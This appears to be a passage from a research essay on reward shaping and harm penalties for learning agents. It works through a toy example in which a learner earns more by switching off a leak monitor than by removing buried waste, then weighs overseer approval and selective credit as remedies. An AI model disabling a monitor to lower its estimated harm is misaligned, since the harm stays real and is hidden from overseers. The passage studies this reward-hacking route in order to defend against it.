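Some developers already give language-model agents rewards for signs of future success. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained web-browsing agents with extra rewards based on intermediate milestones. The success rate of an open model, Gemma3-12B, rose from 6.4% to 43.0% on a set of web tasks. The researchers present potential-based shaping as background but follow a "pragmatic shaping perspective", which gives up the strict guarantee of policy invariance in exchange for signals that are easier to learn from. They also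 claim that the milestones do not bias the agent against its final goal, but the 1999 theorem cannot support that claim without policy invariance.

### Lowering the estimate instead of the harm

A learner penalized for estimated harm is rewarded whenever the estimate falls, even if the actual harm does not. Suppose a downstream monitor records leaks, and the harm critic learns from those records. The monitor records no leaks while it is off, so the critic learns a harm value of 0 for any state in which the monitor is off.

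When the plant starts in s_1 with waste already in the ground, digging it up at a cost of 2 earns 4.56, as before. But switching off the monitor at a cost of 1 earns 6.56 − 1 = 5.56, so a one-step learner switches it off and leaves the waste in the ground. Without the harm charge, it would do neither, since both cost money.

A longer window doesn't help here, because the −c term depends on the same monitor. It helps only if the monitor still records the leak, as it did when the plant moved its waste to a site that the critic misjudged.

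An overseer can also be fooled, but may notice things that a critic trained only on recorded harm cannot. Lindner argues that the early steps of a reward hack often look strange, so an overseer can disapprove of them without working out the whole plan. Someone who saw the plant switch off its monitor could object without knowing about the buried waste. Lindner is less confident about systematic errors. The errors in approval in Camera Dropbox were random, and it is still unclear whether an overseer's consistent biases would sometimes favour the first steps of a hack.

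A designer could give the learner credit for a lower harm estimate only when an overseer understands how the action reduced the harm. Digging would still earn 4.56, while switching off the monitor would lose 1. The designer would have to keep the ordinary refund when harm occurs, or a learner with a longer window would be penalised twice for the same harm. This selective credit would no longer be potential-based, so the policy invariance theorem would not apply. It would also discourage useful discoveries, because the learner would get no credit for neutralising the waste by a method that no overseer could understand.
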